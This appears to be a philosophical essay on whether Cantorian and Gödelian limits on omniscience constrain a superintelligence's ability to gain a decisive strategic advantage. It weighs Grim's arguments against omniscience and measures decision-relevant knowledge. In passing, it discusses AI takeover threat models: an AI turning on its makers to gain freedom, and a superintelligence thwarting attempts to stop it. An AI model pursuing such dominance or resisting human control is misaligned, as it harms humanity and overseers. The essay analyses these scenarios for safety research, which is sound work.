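# Do the limits on omniscience limit a superintelligence's strategic advantage?

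## What is claimed about superintelligence, and what is the objection?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually imagined as a computer system, that would far surpass humans at nearly all kinds of thinking. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued ever since about what one could do, with predictions ranging from the elimination of disease to human extinction. A smaller debate concerns what such a machine could not do. In the half-century after 1890, Georg Cantor, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved theorems about the limits of lists, proofs and programs, which philosophers later used to argue that nothing can know everything. Some writers think these results undercut the grander claims about superintelligence. Others reply that a machine could fall infinitely short of knowing everything and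 still know enough to beat humanity in a contest.

### Omniscience, superintelligence and decisive advantage

The concept of omniscience comes from the philosophy of religion, where it is considered an attribute of God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* entry gives the usual definition, that a being is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. Several philosophers add that it must also believe no false ones. This addition may be redundant, since a being that knew every truth would know which propositions were false and could hardly believe them, but the fuller definition is still the one to keep in mind.

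Omniscience requires knowing every truth, so a single trivial gap rules it out. A being that knew all of physics and nearly all of history, but not whether Julius Caesar sneezed on the morning he crossed the Rubicon, would not be omniscient. A proof that nothing is omniscient can therefore be sound and still leave open how much any given mind knows.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* established much of the vocabulary, defines a superintelligence by comparison with humans, as a mind which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) counts scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the relevant fields. He excludes the computer Deep Blue, which was good only at chess. He also excludes corporations and the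 scientific community, because he thinks they are too loosely integrated to be intellects. A superintelligence could meet this definition without knowing everything, just as a chess grandmaster greatly exceeds a beginner without knowing the best move in every position.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, uses the word in a stronger sense, for something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, that still obeys the laws of physics. This is a sensible choice, because any limit on such a thing also limits anything less intelligent. But a limit on the most powerful mind imaginable does not by itself show how far below that limit humans are.

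The last term is decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom's book defines as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination. The level required depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since it may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. The definition is also hard to apply to history. Readers commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, could not agree whether Cortés had a decisive advantage in Mexico, or whether the United States had one in 1945.

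An AI could do enormous harm without a decisive strategic advantage. If it launched an attack that destroyed both most of humanity and itself, the result would be a catastrophe even though the AI never dominated anything. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) uses the term "major strategic advantage" for cases like this, meaning an advantage large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala also notes that an AI might turn on its makers only to gain room to act on its own, or a position from which to hold off stronger AIs. So even a proof that no AI could gain a decisive advantage would not show that AI is safe.

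### The diagonal method on a small case

A diagonal argument is a proof that takes any supposedly complete list or procedure and builds an item that differs from every entry on the list or that the procedure gets wrong. The idea is Cantor's, and a small example can illustrate it. Suppose someone writes down three lists, each answering the same three yes-or-no questions, and claims that no other lists are possible.

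| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List A | **yes** | no | no |
| List B | yes | **yes** | no |
| List C | no | yes | **no** |
| New list | no | no | yes |

The answers in bold, down the diagonal, are yes, yes, no. Flipping each one gives a new list, no, no, yes. This list differs from list A on question 1, list B on question 2 and list C on question 3, so it is none of the three. The same method would work for any three lists the person had chosen, because flipping the diagonal answers guarantees a disagreement with each list on at least one question.

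In a case this small, we can also show that lists are missing by counting. A set of three things, say an apple, a pear and a plum, has eight subsets: the empty one, three with one fruit, three with two, and the whole set. Each subset corresponds to a list of three yes-or-no answers about whether it contains the apple, the pear and the plum, so there are eight possible lists, and any three leave out five. Cantor showed that flipping works even where this kind of counting fails. For any set, even an infinite one, every attempt to match its members one to one with its subsets misses the subset that the diagonal produces.

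The philosopher Patrick Grim, in *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, applied that result to omniscience, arguing that there is no set of all truths for anyone to know. Turing's version concerns computers and shows that no program can infallibly predict whether any given program will eventually stop. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) recounts the proof. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The prediction would be wrong, so no such predictor can exist, however much computing power it has.

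However, the diagonal method needs at least as many questions as lists, because it flips the answer to a different question for each list. Three questions have eight possible lists of answers, so the diagonal can cover only three of them. It can't produce a new list, because the eight already include every possible one.

### The objection and the reply

The blogger queelius (2025) states the objection bluntly in *Why Artificial Superintelligence Can't Escape the Void*, complaining that many discussions of AI safety assume a machine that is "potentially omniscient (or close enough)". queelius challenges this assumption with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the halting problem (Turing proved that no general method can predict whether any given program will stop) and Gregory Chaitin's work on randomness. A more scholarly paper, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025),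 uses proofs in the style of Gödel and Turing to argue that a system that is both accurate and trusted, under strict definitions of those words, cannot match humans on every task. The journalist Marshall (2018), in *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge*, presented a theorem by the physicist David Wolpert as a humbling message for "would-be super intelligences".

Reduced to its steps, the objection runs:

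- O1. The hopes and fears about superintelligence suppose an agent that knows everything, or so nearly everything that the gaps make no difference.
- O2. No agent can know every truth, settle every question or predict every event.
- O3. Among the things an agent must miss are things it would need in order to do what people hope or fear.
- O4. So the hopes and fears rest on an impossibility.

Most of the mathematics goes into O2, but the conclusion depends equally on O3, which its supporters tend to pass over quickly. For instance, queelius starts from the fact that no algorithm can tell of every program whether it halts, and infers that a superintelligence cannot determine whether its own alignment protocols will succeed. This doesn't follow, because a question that no algorithm can answer for every program may still be answerable for a particular one. The essay also treats the limits as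 a reason for more worry, not less. If nobody can verify that a powerful system will behave well, we can't count on a superintelligence to prove itself safe, and the essay ends by recommending bounded systems that accept human intervention.

The reply is that O2 is true but the rest of the objection fails. It relies on two terms. A totality is everything of some kind taken together, such as all truths or all programs. Decision-relevant knowledge, the kind that matters in a contest, consists of answers to questions where at least one possible answer would change which available action is best. For example, a general choosing between two mountain passes needs to know which of them snow has blocked, but not whether the number of stones along the road is odd or even, because neither answer would change which pass is best.

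- R1. The theorems rule out complete knowledge of certain totalities, and guaranteed correctness across them.
- R2. Winning a contest takes only a finite body of decision-relevant knowledge.
- R3. Nothing in the theorems holds a machine's share of that knowledge near the human level.
- R4. So a machine could be subject to every one of these limits and still know far more than humanity of what matters in the contest.

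The mathematics supports R1. *What AI Cannot Solve* states that the limits on computation "do not make every individual instance unsolvable". For R4, a reader who commented on Heninger and Johnson's essay describes an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, all working together and each thinking at a hundred times human speed. Such an AI would not be omniscient, but it would be far more capable than humans. The reader argued that the essay had merged two questions, whether a superintelligence would know everything and whether there is a lot of room above the human level, and that one can consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second.

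The reply has its own weaknesses. R1 seems weakest for prediction. An opponent who learns what the machine expects and does something else has falsified a particular forecast, possibly a very useful one, and this doesn't involve any exotic totality. R4 doesn't establish that a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, because it is a conclusion about knowledge and such an advantage is a matter of power.

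### Eight claims

"Superintelligence would be godlike" is too vague to refute. It helps to break it into claims that a theorem could actually hit. A superintelligence would:

1. know every truth;
2. know every knowable truth;
3. settle any well-posed question;
4. predict any event;
5. know itself completely and certify its successors, meaning guarantee that the systems it builds or becomes will behave as intended;
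6. be the most intelligent agent possible;
7. know far more than humanity of what matters in a contest;
8. be able to win control against all opposition.

The list runs roughly from strongest to weakest. Knowing every truth would imply claims 2 to 5, at least if every well-posed question has a true answer and there are already truths about the future, which some philosophers deny. Claim 6 is of a different type. If omniscience is impossible, even the best possible agent lacks it, so an agent could satisfy claim 6 but not claim 1. Claim 8 does not follow from any of the others, since a being might know everything and still have no way out of its cell.

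The difference between Claims 1 and 2, which sound alike, rests on a short argument by the logician Frederic Fitch, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* entry presents. Suppose that Caesar did sneeze and that nobody ever knows it. Then "Caesar sneezed and nobody ever knows it" is also a truth. Nobody could know this longer truth, because anyone who did would know that Caesar sneezed, and then it would be false that nobody ever knows. So if any truth is never known, there is another that is unknowable, and an agent that knew everything knowable would still not know everything.

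### Who holds them?

Published statements of claims 1 to 6 are scarce, at least as claims about a machine that someone might build. Claim 1 appears mostly in the writing of people who reject it. In *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible*, Laforte says proponents believe that a superintelligence will know things that people cannot currently understand. Laforte then interprets this as the much stronger view that it will know everything, all at once. Heninger and Johnson are more careful, but they too attribute a belief to others. They say people often assume "implicitly" that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power, which makes the attribution hard to check.

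The physicist Frank Tipler did predict an omniscient being. He believes that life will eventually take control of all the matter and energy in the universe, and he calls the final state the Omega Point. In organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he calls it omniscient because its knowledge of the physical world, itself included, is as complete as such knowledge can be. This is nearer to claim 2 than to claim 1, and it includes part of claim 5. His prediction also depends on his hypothesis that the information stored becomes infinite at the end of time. Hardly anyone who worries about AI in the coming decades has such a being in mind.

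Claim 4 has a precursor in Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew the position of every object and every force acting on it, and could therefore see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson think this idea is one source of the expectation that enough intelligence would excel at anything. But Laplace was explaining determinism, not forecasting that anyone would build such an intelligence, and he thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from it.

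The statements closest to claims 3 and 5 are Bostrom's. In 2003 he wrote that he could hardly think of a problem that a superintelligence could not "either solve or at least help us solve". By itself this comes close to claim 3, but his examples are practical problems (disease, poverty, environmental destruction and unnecessary suffering), and helping with a problem is much less than solving it. In the same paper he argues that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal "can be relied on to stay friendly", because an agent judges any change to itself by its present goals. An agent that wants X will therefore not choose to become one that wants Y if this makes X less likely. He restricts the argument to systems with an explicit goal structure. The argument is also about motive, whereas claim 5 requires proof that the agent's next version will share its goals. An agent may be unable to prove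 this however much it wants to keep them.

Claim 6 has a precise theoretical counterpart in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that is optimal on average across all computable environments. No computer can run AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), by a Google DeepMind group that includes Hutter, places human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) low on a scale, artificial superintelligence (ASI) well above it, and AIXI at the upper end. On this account, real systems can approach AIXI but not reach it, so no actual superintelligence satisfies claim 6.

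The same paper contains probably the clearest recent rejection of omniscience from inside the industry, under the heading "ASI is neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would constrain any superintelligence.

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | How fast information travels, how fast and how cheaply a machine can compute, and how much information a finite region can hold |
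| Real time | Experiments on weather, organisms, economies and the like, where no simulation is precise enough to replace waiting |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter are possible with finite space and energy, and how quickly anyone can build them |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Prediction and control by an agent with incomplete knowledge and measurements of finite precision |
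| Complexity theory | Problems that take impractical amounts of computation, though often only in the worst case |
| Logic | What a formal system can prove and what a program can decide, following Gödel and Turing |

Only the last row rests directly on diagonal arguments. Several of the others look more likely to matter in a real contest. For example, if a cell culture takes three months to grow, a machine has to wait three months, however clever it is. Genewein and colleagues caution that the limits do not easily allow predictions about which concrete capabilities are possible. Their examples are curing ageing, simulating a full human brain and restoring the pre-industrial climate. Someone could accept all six rows and still not know whether a superintelligence would manage any of these.

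Serious authors do hold claim 7, or something very like it. In *Superintelligence* (2009, a short essay with the same title as his later book), Bostrom expected such a machine to be "super-effective at creating plans and strategies" and at persuading and manipulating people. Genewein and colleagues build a version of the claim into their definition, under which a superintelligence must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Even Heninger and Johnson, who set out to find limits, grant that there are "undoubtedly many tasks" with ample room for improvement above the human level. Claim 7 is slightly stronger than these views, because it compares the machine with humanity as a whole. In 2003 Bostrom said only that a superintelligence would "possibly" be better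 at research than all humans taken together. A contest also depends partly on facts that intelligence alone does not supply, such as where the other side keeps its reserves.

Claim 8 also has a real proponent in Bostrom, who wrote in 2003 that the first superintelligence would "quite possibly" be unrivalled, able to bring about almost any possible outcome and to thwart any attempt to stop it. His reasons are its superior planning and the technologies it could develop, including weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely. He does not assume omniscience, so O1 fits his argument poorly. A different criticism does address his argument, and it needs no theorem. *Superintelligence 8*, a later post from the same reading group, reports that the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain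 in power.

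## What does Cantor's argument prove about knowing every truth?

Patrick Grim's Cantorian argument most directly challenges the first of the eight claims, that a superintelligence would know every truth. Grim was writing about God, not machines, and in *Problems with Omniscience* he insists that an omniscient being must know literally everything. It isn't enough to know all of some limited class of truths, or everything that a being of its kind could know. By that last standard, he points out, every stone would be omniscient, because there is nothing a stone could know. His argument therefore isn't aimed at a being that merely knows a great deal.

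### Cantor's theorem

The argument relies on Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members. You can show this for a set of three fruits by counting, but infinite sets need a proof.

Take any set S. It has at least as many subsets as members, because each member x has a subset to itself, {x}. To see that S has strictly more subsets, suppose someone proposes a rule f that gives each member x a subset f(x) as its partner, and claims that the rule leaves no subset without a partner. Some members may belong to their partner subsets and others may not. Let D contain exactly those that do not:

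D = {x in S : x is not in f(x)}

If the claim were right, some member d would have D as its partner, so f(d) = D. If d belongs to D, then by the definition of D it is not in f(d), which is D itself. If d does not belong to D, then it meets the condition for being in D, so it does belong. Both cases are contradictory, so D has no partner and the rule misses a subset. The argument works for any f, so every such rule misses at least one subset.

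D is again the flipped diagonal, so for every x, exactly one of D and f(x) contains x. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* derives Russell's paradox from the same construction. In that paradox, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not.

### From subsets to truths

Grim published this version of his argument in 1988. In steps, it runs:

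- G1. Suppose that there is a set T of all truths.
- G2. Each subset of T has a truth of its own. Pick any truth, say that seven is prime. Either it belongs to the subset or it does not, and whichever is the case is a truth about that subset.
- G3. So there are at least as many truths as subsets of T.
- G4. By Cantor's theorem, T has more subsets than members.
- G5. So there are more truths than members of T. T leaves some truths out, which contradicts G1, and there is no set of all truths.
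- G6. If a being were omniscient, what it knew would form a set of all truths.
- G7. So there is no omniscient being.

For example, one subset of T contains just the truths that snow is white and that seven is prime. That this subset contains the truth that seven is prime is itself a further truth. Nobody would ever need to know it, but T should already contain it. Adding the missing truths to T does not complete it, because the larger set has still more subsets, and there is a further truth about each one. It does not matter that nobody could write all these truths down, because Grim means true propositions or facts, not sentences in some language.

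The argument first mentions a knower in G6. This extra premise, which I'll call the set premise, lets the argument move from a result about sets to one about minds, and most of the dispute is about it.

The argument also works for some narrower kinds of truth. Grim's condition is that any truth about what belongs to a set of such truths must also be a truth of that kind. Truths of metamathematics, the study of mathematical systems, may meet this condition, depending on how broadly one defines the subject. *Truth without truths* (Catterson, 2023) makes a similar argument about contingent truths, which could have been false. If a set contains only contingent truths, it is usually also contingent that all its members are true, and this gives another contingent truth for each such set. There is therefore no set of all contingent truths either.

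### Does knowing every truth require a set?

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a prominent defender of theism, rejected the premise that omniscience requires a set of all truths in a correspondence published as *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim 1993). He was inclined to agree that there is no such set, but he saw no reason why an omniscient being should need one. To be omniscient is to know each true proposition, and neither this definition nor the usual one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a set.

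Lembke (2012), in *Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem*, sides with Plantinga and borrows an example from Richard Cartwright. We can talk about all the cookies in a jar without supposing that the jar's contents include or form a further object called the set of cookies. Catterson mentions a similar example from set theory, where mathematicians prove theorems about every set even though standard set theory has no set of all sets.

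Grim first answered that logicians explain "every" using a set of things for it to range over. He doubted that "every proposition" had a clear meaning without such a set. Plantinga replied that the explanation already uses the word "every". Logicians count "everything is red" as true if every member of the relevant set is red, which does not help someone who does not understand "every".

Grim's better answer was to restate the argument without sets. Let the t's be any truths, however many, such as all the truths that some being knows. Some properties apply to one or more of the t's. Add to these one property that applies to nothing. Any one-to-one pairing of the t's with these properties leaves out the property of *being a t that lacks the property paired with it*. No t can be paired with that property, for the same reason that no member of S could be paired with D. So there are more properties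 than t's. But for each property there is a distinct truth, for instance that it is a property. There are therefore more truths than t's, so the t's were not all the truths.

In *Problems with Omniscience*, Grim states the argument entirely in plural terms. Whatever truths we start with, there are too many truths about one or more of them to pair one-to-one with the originals. He does not assume that the original truths form a single thing, so replying that truth is a "many" and not a "one" does not answer the argument.

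In an earlier version of the argument, which Grim credits to David Boyer, there is one archangel for each possible selection from the truths God knows, and each archangel knows exactly the truths in its selection. God would know at least one truth about each archangel, and so at least as many truths as there are archangels. But by Cantor's reasoning, there would be more archangels than truths God knows.

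Plantinga responded by denying that the troublesome property exists. He argued that not every description picks out a property, and that this one is suspect. If the properties in question include themselves and each is paired with itself, the description yields the property of not applying to oneself, which leads to a version of Russell's paradox. He would rather give up an obscure property than an obvious truth such as "every proposition is either true or not true".

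Grim thought the problem would return even if the description picked out no property. There would still be a truth about each description, so the argument could start again with descriptions in place of properties. He also complained that Plantinga had no general rule for deciding which diagonal constructions to reject. Rejecting all of them would invalidate a good deal of mathematics, including standard results about infinite sets. Plantinga admitted that he had no such rule, but said that when several plausible premises lead to a contradiction, the sensible course is to give up the least plausible one. He didn't think philosophy usually offers anything better.

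One of Plantinga's objections was that Grim's conclusion defeats itself. If Grim is right, no proposition can be about all propositions, but that claim is itself about all propositions. At least one premise of Grim's argument is also about all propositions, so if the argument were sound, that premise would not exist.

Grim called this "a beautiful and deep piece of work" and changed his approach. Whenever someone proposed a particular being as omniscient, or a particular collection as containing every truth, he would use the argument to show that it fell short, without asserting the general conclusion. Plantinga was not persuaded, because the particular versions still seemed to need premises that presuppose talk about all propositions. Lembke adds that the same tactic would work equally well against the harmless statement that all existing things exist, and takes this as a sign that something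 is wrong with the tactic.

Plantinga and Grim agreed that their intuitions clashed, and they did not resolve the disagreement. Grim's later statements differ on how strong the argument is. Lembke quotes him as having the "gravest second thoughts" about the aspect of his work that Plantinga's self-defeat objection targets. Lembke also quotes a later paper, written with Nicholas Rescher, in which Grim denies that Cantor's theorem is enough reason to call such vast collections impossible. Yet in *Problems with Omniscience*, Grim describes the logical case against omniscience, which includes this argument, as "as close to a knock-down argument as one ever gets".

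Philosophers have not settled the matter since. *The Paradox of Omniscience* (Asfandiyārpūr and Yūsufiyān, 2026) critically examines the Cantorian argument. The logical tools are also in dispute, as in Kentaro Fujimoto's *Against Plural Comprehension* (Journal for the Philosophy of Mathematics, 2025). Plural comprehension is roughly the principle that if anything meets a condition, there are some things that are all and only the things that meet it. A plural version of Grim's argument needs a principle like this to construct its diagonal.

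### Other ways out

A defender of omniscience who doesn't want to rely on Plantinga's reply has several alternatives. None is free.

| Escape | Cost |
|---|---|
| Call the truths a "proper class", a collection that cannot belong to any other collection | The class of all truths could not even form a pair with the class of all falsehoods, which Grim finds unacceptable. |
| Adopt New Foundations, W. V. O. Quine's set theory, which blocks the usual proof of Cantor's theorem | The theory lacks a fully general principle of mathematical induction, a basic method for proving things about all whole numbers. |
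| Divide truth into levels, each applying only to statements on lower levels | No concept of truth covers all the levels, so there is no such thing as knowing every truth. |
| Change the logic to allow "plena", collections with as many members as sub-collections | Grim expects this to mean giving up, at least in full generality, the law that every proposition is true or false, the law that none is both, or both laws. |
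| Treat truth as a mass, like water, and not as a collection of separate truths | Catterson, who favours this escape, has to deny that propositions come in definite, countable units. |
| Say that an omniscient being is directly aware of facts and has no need of propositions | The problem returns, because each set of facts yields the further fact that the set exists. |

### If Grim is right, and if he is wrong

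If Grim is right, claim 1 is incoherent, because no being, however intelligent, could know every truth. Grim compares complete knowledge to a largest whole number, on the grounds that any body of knowledge leaves out some truth, so there is always a larger one. But a number can be very large without being the largest, and Grim's argument likewise doesn't rule out a machine that knows a great deal.

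If Grim is wrong, Cantor's argument doesn't show that omniscience is incoherent. It still doesn't follow that anything is omniscient, or that anyone could build something omniscient. Many machines face a separate obstacle, which Grim discusses in the same paper. Suppose that everything a knower knows follows by ordinary rules of proof from a list of axioms that a program could generate. If the axioms are consistent and include basic arithmetic, then by Gödel's theorem there is some truth about numbers that the knower doesn't know. Such a machine would not be omniscient even if Plantinga were right on every point.

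So the step in the objection that denies omniscience to every agent (O2) does not depend entirely on Cantor's argument, at least for machines like these. The dispute between Plantinga and Grim matters more for whether omniscience is coherent than for whether a computer could achieve it.

### Is it easier to know every knowable truth?

Claim 2 seems safer. Even if a superintelligence could not know every truth, it might know every truth that is knowable. Some philosophers of religion, including William Hasker and Richard Swinburne, make a similar claim about God. They hold that God knows everything God can know, which leaves out some truths about what people will freely do.

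Grim's original argument does not refute this view. It shows that there is no set of all truths, but there could still be a set of the truths known by a being that misses some. In *Grim Variations*, Lampert and Waldrop settle this question using the most trivial truths available, self-identities such as the truth that 2 is 2 or that Hesperus is Hesperus. If any truths are knowable, these should be. They argue as follows.

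1. Suppose that there is a set S of all true self-identities.
2. For each subset P of S, there is a true self-identity p(P), the proposition that P is P.
3. Different subsets have different propositions. If P is not the same set as Q, then p(P) is not the same proposition as p(Q).
4. Some of these propositions may belong to the very subset they are about, and others may not. Let R be the set of those that do not: R = {x in S : for some subset P of S, x = p(P) and x is not in P}.
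5. R is itself a subset of S, so there is a proposition p(R), that R is R.
6. Suppose that p(R) is not in R. Then it does not belong to the subset it is about, so it meets the condition for being in R. It must therefore be in R after all.
7. But if p(R) is in R, then by the definition of R there is some subset P such that p(R) = p(P) and p(R) is not in P. By step 3, P can only be R. So p(R) is not in R, which contradicts step 6.

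So there is no set of all true self-identities. This version builds its diagonal directly, without using Cantor's theorem as a separate step. Even these trivial truths are too numerous to form a set, because there is one for every set, and in standard set theory there are too many sets to form a set.

If there were a set of all knowable truths, the self-identities in it would also form a set. Since every self-identity is knowable, that set would be S, which does not exist. So there is no set of all knowable truths. The same reasoning applies if we exclude truths that depend on words like "I" or "now", since self-identities don't need them. Lampert and Waldrop also give a second argument against the restricted views, about self-referential sentences. They conclude that perfect logical reasoning is enough to produce the paradoxes, even without the enormous range of an omniscient being's knowledge.

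However, they say that restricted omniscience is false only "insofar as it entails that there is a set" of all the truths God knows. This is a weaker form of the set premise. Anyone who accepts Plantinga's reply for claim 1 can use it for claim 2, by saying that the being knows each knowable truth and that these truths need not form a set. Anyone who accepts Grim's restatement without sets should expect a similar restatement here. Restricting claim 2 to knowable truths therefore makes it no safer from this argument than claim 1.

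The word "knowable" does make a difference if it means knowable *by a machine*. Lampert and Waldrop discuss God, who is supposed to know every logical truth, including that each set is identical to itself, even if no finite description could single out that set. A computer works with finite strings. If it can know only what those strings can express, it can't know most of these self-identities, and step 2 fails when we restrict it to truths the computer could know. Those truths could form an ordinary set, and a machine might know all of them without contradicting anything Cantor proved. But that would be a much smaller achievement than claim 2 suggests, and it would not count as omniscience by Grim's rules.

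## Does the argument reach a finite body of useful knowledge?

Winning a war or opening a safe doesn't require knowing infinitely many truths. Whether Cantor's argument rules out knowing even the facts that matter in a particular contest depends on a condition in both Grim's argument and its generalisation to narrower kinds of truth.

### The closure condition

A kind of truth is closed if every collection of truths of that kind yields a further truth of the same kind, and different collections yield different truths. The truths of a closed kind cannot form a set, because the set would need a different member for each of its subsets, and by Cantor's theorem every set has more subsets than members. Lampert and Waldrop treat this as a general method for attacking claims to know all truths of some kind.

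It can be hard to tell from its description whether a kind is closed. Self-identities sound trivial, but they are closed because every set is identical to itself. The truths that someone could state in English in a hundred words or fewer cover most of what anyone has ever wanted to know, but they are not closed. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows only about 10^500 strings of that length, so there can't be a separate truth of this kind for every collection of such truths.

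A defender of omniscience who limits the claim to some kind of truth may gain nothing, and has to check each time whether there is a separate truth of that kind for every set of such truths. Limiting the claim to a finite list always works. A list of n truths has 2^n subsets, which is always more than n, so it can't have a separate member for each subset.

### A list of three truths

Suppose a general choosing between two mountain passes knows three things:

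- Snow has blocked the north pass.
- The south pass is open.
- The bridge below the south pass will carry wagons.

This list has eight subsets, and there is a different truth about each one, for instance that all its members are true. None of these eight truths is on the list, because each is about a set, and the truths on the list are about passes and a bridge.

We can apply the diagonal construction to this list. It collects the listed truths that are about some subset but don't belong to it. None of the three is about a subset, so the collection is empty, and the truth about it is that every member of the empty set is true. This is trivially correct, and it isn't on the list. The construction always produces a missing truth, but that is a contradiction only if the list is supposed to contain all truths, and the general never claimed to have a complete list.

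The eight further truths would not help the general either. Each follows from the original three in one step, so it holds whenever they do, and learning it would not change the general's estimate of anything else. The membership truths in Grim's own version are even less useful, since they hold regardless of the weather. Adding the eight to the list makes eleven truths, with 2,048 subsets and as many truths about them, but the right decision is still to send the army south.

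A general who doesn't know that snow has blocked the north pass would benefit from learning it. The general would also benefit from learning that snow has blocked the north pass and that P is P, where P is any set you like. If P can be any set of helpful truths, then the kind "truths that would help the general" is closed, and there is no set of all of them. So we can't defend the finite list by saying that only finitely many truths are useful. The general needs only enough truths to choose the right pass, and any one of the truths above would do, so counting truths is a poor way to measure useful knowledge.

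### What makes a fact worth knowing

Decision theory measures knowledge by its effect on choices. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines a decision problem as a set of actions together with a payoff u(a, θ) for taking action a when the world is in state θ. The value of a signal s, such as a scout's report, is the improvement it brings in the expected payoff:

value of s = E[ max over a of E(u(a, θ) | s) ] − max over a of E(u(a, θ))

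The first term is what the agent can expect by waiting for the signal and then choosing the best action. The second is what it can expect by choosing now.

Suppose the general knows only that exactly one pass is open, with a 70% chance that it is the south one. Getting through is worth 1 and getting stuck is worth 0. Without more information, the best choice is south, with an expected payoff of 0.7. A scout who is always right raises this to 1, so is worth 0.3. A scout who is right 80% of the time is worth 0.1, because the general should follow every report and would then get through 80% of the time. But a scout who is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. If this scout reports that the north pass is open, the chance that it is open rises only from 30% to 39%, so the general should still go south.

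The third scout provides evidence, but not enough to change the decision. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) gives the general rule that information has value if and only if it has some chance of producing beliefs under which a currently optimal action is no longer optimal. This rule makes "decision-relevant knowledge" precise.

### Measuring it in bits

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Since k such questions can separate 2^k possibilities, learning which of m actions is best takes at most log₂ m bits, and may take fewer if the agent already has some idea. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, measure the missing information by the entropy of the best action, which is roughly the average number of bits the agent still needs. For the general, who starts with odds of 70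 to 30, this entropy is about 0.88 bits.

Russo and Van Roy point out that uncertainty about how well every action would do is never smaller than uncertainty about which action would do best, and can be much larger. An agent can therefore be quite ignorant about the world and still need only a few more bits of information to identify its best action.

A thief needs only a finite amount of information to open a safe with a six-digit code. There are a million possible codes, so identifying the right one takes log₂ of a million, or about 19.9, bits of information, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough. There are infinitely many truths about the safe, including its history, the exact composition of its steel and all the sets to which those truths belong, but the thief can ignore nearly all of them. If the thief learns that the code is a date from the past hundred years, about 15 more bits are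 needed to identify it.

The number of bits measures how much information is missing, not how hard it is to obtain. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to open the safe if somebody answered them truthfully. But trying a code reveals only whether that code is right. The first attempt will almost certainly fail, so its result supplies about 0.00002 bits on average. Trying codes in turn would take half a million attempts on average, or about eight weeks at ten seconds each. If the code is random, a superintelligence would need just as many guesses on average. To open the safe sooner, it would have to find another way in, perhaps by talking to the owner.

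The number of bits also doesn't measure how much is at stake. One bit might decide a war or a trivial detail. Van Rooij compares ways of measuring the value of questions and answers, and argues that in general we should take utilities into account as well as information.

The formula needs adjusting when there are infinitely many actions. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) notes that the entropy of the best action becomes infinite when actions vary continuously, so it uses the entropy of a rounded-off version of the unknown quantity instead. For example, a gunner can aim in infinitely many directions, but if a tenth of a degree is close enough, he only has to distinguish 3,600 directions, which takes less than 12 bits.

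### Finite does not mean easy

In a contest with several moves, a complete plan has to cover everything the agent might observe along the way. Suppose there are 10 actions to choose from, 2 possible observations after each action, and 10 steps. The plan needs one entry for the first step, two for the second, four for the third, and so on up to 512 for the tenth, which makes 1,023 entries. Each entry can be any of the 10 actions, so there are 10^1023 possible plans. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (Aras, Dutech and Charpillet, 2007) gives a formula that produces the same number.

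Specifying the best of these plans takes about 3,400 bits, the length of a short email. Finding it by checking every plan is impossible, because there are far more plans than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

However, finding the best plan takes less computation than checking every plan. Aras and colleagues describe a plan as a selection from the possible sequences of actions and observations. In this example there are about 5.4 × 10^12 sequences, a large but not absurd number. Their method solved a standard problem with two agents and four steps in 72 seconds, while the only earlier algorithm able to solve it had needed several hours. But each further step in the example multiplies the number of sequences by about 20, so 20 steps would give about 5.5 × 10^25.

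A good plan may also be much shorter than the maximum. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that each possible history might call for a different action, but also describes policies that fit into a small decision tree. Under one such policy, a robot delivers coffee if it is in the office and otherwise goes there, with an exception for collecting mail. Even so, finding the best plan can be hard. Planning with incomplete observations is, in general, PSPACE-complete, according to *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015). It is therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method is fast in every case.

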